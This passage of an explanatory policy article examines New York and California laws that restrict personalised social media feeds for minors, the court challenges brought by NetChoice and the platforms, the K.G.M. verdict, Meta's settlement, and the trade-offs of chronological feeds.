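| Her search for "barre chords" | Yes, for the results of that search |
| The next part of a series by the same teacher | Yes |
| A spam or accuracy score that is the same for every viewer | Yes, because it is not information about her |
| How long other people watched a video | Probably, for the same reason |
| Her own viewing time, likes and skips | No |
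| Her bookmarks and survey answers | No |
| Topics she chose when she joined | Probably not |
| Her home town, stored in her profile | Probably not |

She chose her topics deliberately and stated them openly, but the exception for requests mentions only specific posts, accounts, pages and groups, not topics. She could follow ten guitar teachers or search for guitar lessons every day, but the app probably couldn't save "guitar" as an interest and fill her feed with lessons from accounts she doesn't follow. Tech Policy Press' *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act* likewise reads the ban as covering past engagement and, apparently, demographics and known interests.

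The law also restricts what the app can learn from a rejection. If she taps "not interested" on a dieting video, the app can hide that video because she asked it to. But New York's wording seems to prevent the app from showing her fewer similar videos in future, because that would mean ranking by a past interaction. The Commission, by contrast, complained that "not interested" had too little lasting effect on TikTok.

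Other people's engagement can still shape a child's feed. Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* describes the default as posts from chosen accounts in a set sequence, such as newest first. The statute itself seems to allow other feeds too, including a list of the videos that the public as a whole watches longest. Such a list couldn't adapt to the child's own weaknesses, but it could favour videos that most people find hard to stop watching.

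### Consent, age checks and penalties

In New York, a platform can give a child a personalised feed if a parent consents. The platform must first tell the child that it can't legally provide the feed without that consent, and ask whether it may contact a parent. If the child agrees, the platform notifies the parent and offers a way to consent. The parent must also pass an age check. Either the parent or the child can withdraw consent later, and the platform can't deny the child access or charge more because either of them refused. The same law requires separate permission for notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.

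Adults are affected too, because a platform has to establish that someone is over 18 before it personalises their feed, and a ticked box is not enough. Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark* describes three permitted methods: estimating age from a selfie or voice recording, inferring it from other verified information, or confirming it with identification. A platform that accepts government documents must also offer an alternative. Inference can draw on a person's activity on the platform, so a company might use a child's behaviour to work out that she is a child and then have to ignore that behaviour when ranking her feed. Platforms have to delete the information they collect for age checks and may not use it for anything else.

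The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation, but only after July 24, 2027, according to Mondaq. The total penalty would depend on how courts count violations. If each child were one violation, a platform that wrongly personalised the feeds of 20,000 minors could owe up to $100 million.

Until January 1, 2027, California's SB 976 restricts the feed only if the operator actually knows that the user is a minor, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. From that date, the restriction applies unless the operator has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. A second California law, AB 1709, starts the same day and removes the parental choice for younger teenagers.

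| | New York SAFE for Kids | California SB 976 | California AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Can a parent allow a personalised feed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autoplay | Not part of the feed definition | Not part of the feed definition | Banned |
| Next step | Takes effect January 25, 2027 | Wider age rule from January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

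### Whether ranking is protected speech

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and companies argue that it protects how they arrange other people's posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that compiling a feed can be expressive when a platform applies its own content rules. The majority did not decide whether a feed that responds solely to users' behavior is also expressive.

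NetChoice, the technology trade group in that case, sued over SB 976 the same year. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the law restricts minors' access to protected speech and impairs adults' access as well. On December 31, 2024, a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications and its disclosure requirements but declined to block the restriction on feeds, according to *Judge Allows California Regulation of Addictive Feeds to Go Into Effect* (2024) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief supporting the state.

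The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected most of NetChoice's claims in September 2025 (Reuters, *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld*, 2025). The ruling did not settle whether every personalised feed falls outside the First Amendment. NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole, and Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, explains that those who bring such challenges now face a heavy burden. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which campaigns for laws of this kind.

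Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. On August 5, 2026, Judge Davila refused to stop California from enforcing SB 976 against them (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila 2026). He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc 2026). He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but is only predicting when it shows cat videos to someone who will probably watch them, since its managers need not have any opinion of the videos.

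Davila's distinction works for a feed that ranks by a single prediction, but real feeds are harder to classify. A prediction affects the order only once someone gives it a weight. Facebook expressed a view about what its feed was for when it gave a significant comment 30 times the points of a like. YouTube's formula also combines predictions of what a viewer will enjoy with scores for how authoritative a video is. Such feeds do not respond "solely" to behaviour, so their owners' cases may not raise the question the Supreme Court left open.

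California could more persuasively argue that its law leaves most of those judgements alone. A platform can still demote spam, promote authoritative news and remove posts about self-harm for everyone, but it can no longer tailor the selection to a particular child. The companies can answer that tailoring a recommendation is itself expressive, as when a bookseller suggests a novel after hearing what a customer enjoyed. EPIC's *Amicus Briefs* rejects this kind of comparison for systems that track users and show them whatever held similar people's attention longest. A ranking model needs only to predict how the user will respond, without forming a view of the item as a bookseller usually does.

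The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that teenagers have their own right to receive posts that other users wrote. This argument doesn't depend on whether ranking is the company's speech. Mackey (2026) describes the group's brief, filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation, in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*. Even a feed that only reflects a user's own behavior can show them speech they would otherwise miss. The state can reply that teenagers remain free to search and to follow whomever they like. But a 14-year-old with a rare illness may not know what to search for, and a recommendation could help her find other people who have it.

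On August 21, Davila again refused to block the law (Field, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, 2026). In September, the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to stop enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). California replied in October that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The court will probably hear arguments in spring 2027, after the wider age rule takes effect.

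The same three companies sued over AB 1709 on November 4. They also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. TikTok's strongest point is that AB 1709 prevents parents from allowing a feed they want their child to have. The Los Angeles Times article *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) quotes its lawyers describing a mother who has set a 30-minute daily limit and wants her 15-year-old to have a For You feed that introduces her to musicians and science teachers. *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that California declined on December 3 to delay enforcement voluntarily, arguing that the companies had waited too long to sue.

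On November 23, NetChoice asked a federal judge in Manhattan to block New York's law. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports that the group objects to state interference in how platforms arrange speech and to the loss of privacy for adults who want to keep a personalised feed. The second objection would remain even if the judge agreed with Davila about mirrors, because adults would still have to go through an age check for a feed they could previously get without one. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in New York.

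### The K.G.M. verdict and Meta's settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a young woman whom court papers call K.G.M., said that compulsive use of the two platforms since childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

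The trial judge let the case proceed despite Section 230 because she treated the claim as one about the companies' own design choices. She told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. The claim covered recommendation algorithms as well as features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and the verdict did not divide the harm among them. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that ranking by personal data injured her, and no evidence that a chronological feed would have prevented the injury.

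Both companies said they would appeal. Recommendation may be the hardest part of the design theory to defend, because choosing which posts to show is more like publishing than sending a notification is. In separate federal cases over social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit said in August that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The court said it had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal at that stage, so it did not decide whether the defence would succeed.

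Meta settled with a group of states the same month. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that Meta could pay $17.1 billion according to New York, or about $18 billion according to Meta. Part of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures, which neither has agreed to do. Facebook and Instagram must set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. Teenagers can choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make it the default.

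That last term is much weaker than New York's law, under which a child's feed isn't personalised unless a parent allows it. Few users ever adjust a control, so if teenagers and their parents behave like other users, nearly all of them will keep the ranked feed.

### What a ban on personal data removes

The best argument for banning the use of personal data is that a ban stops a feed from concentrating on one child's weakness. A feed that ignores a user's behaviour, unlike the one in the earlier calculation, can't show her more dieting videos because she lingers on them. It could still show too many, but she would see no more of them than a child with no interest in dieting.

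Ignoring behaviour also has a drawback. In a hypothetical example, two girls use an app that ranks videos by expected viewing time in seconds.

| | Dieting video | Guitar lesson | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for Ana | 8 | 50 | Guitar |
| Forecast for Beth | 60 | 10 | Dieting |
| Average for all users | 25 | 15 | Dieting |

When the app uses personal data, Ana gets the guitar lesson and Beth gets the dieting video. If the app complies by ranking everything by the public average, both girls get the dieting video first. This stops Beth's feed from adding more and more dieting videos, but it makes Ana's feed worse. If the app complies by showing only accounts they follow, neither girl sees a dieting video from a stranger, but Ana won't discover a new guitar teacher in her feed.

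The ban treats considered and impulsive preferences alike. Suppose Beth tells the app in a survey that she regrets watching the dieting videos and wants fewer. Without her parents' consent, the app can't use that answer to rank her feed. Google makes a related objection in its suit over AB 1709, saying that personalised recommendations help young people find age-appropriate videos. Moehring and colleagues instead propose a default recommender designed for long-term value, which could use Beth's answer.

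The alternative, a duty to serve a child's long-term value, may be harder to write into American law. Another California statute, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, restricted uses of data that were materially detrimental to children or not in their best interests. Johnson explains that the Ninth Circuit found those standards unconstitutionally vague in March 2026 because companies could not tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings would count. A duty to serve long-term value could face the same objection. A rule about which data a ranker may use is cruder, but a company can tell what to remove and an inspector can check.

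Chronological feeds are biased towards accounts that post often. Suppose Ana follows ten friends who each post once a day and two creators who each post 20 times. If she looks at the newest 25 of the day's 50 posts, about 20 will come from the creators and five from her friends. If the creators double their output, fewer than three of the newest 25 will come from her friends on average. The creators gain attention by posting more, even though the feed uses no predictions about Ana.

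The statutes allow apps to correct this. Ana can ask the app to put her friends first, and the app could limit every account to three posts a day in the main feed without using any information about her. That would leave 16 posts, including all ten from her friends. The objection is therefore stronger against a plain chronological feed, which companies may choose because it is cheap and easy to defend, than against the laws.

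There is little evidence about children. The 2020 experiments, in which chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, included only adults. A similar drop among teenagers would support the laws if it mostly removed time they regretted spending. The experiments didn't test that, and teenagers who leave one app may switch to another that is too small for New York's rules to cover.

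Legislators could let feeds use more of children's considered preferences by adding an exception for topics a child selects and her answers to survey questions. Beth could then ask for fewer dieting videos and expect the app to save that preference. But the exception would also let a child with an eating disorder ask for more of them, and a company could put "more like this?" after every video until it learned nearly as much from the answers as it had from viewing time. A workable exception would probably have to limit how often the platform can ask, and give requests to see less of something more weight than requests to see more of it.
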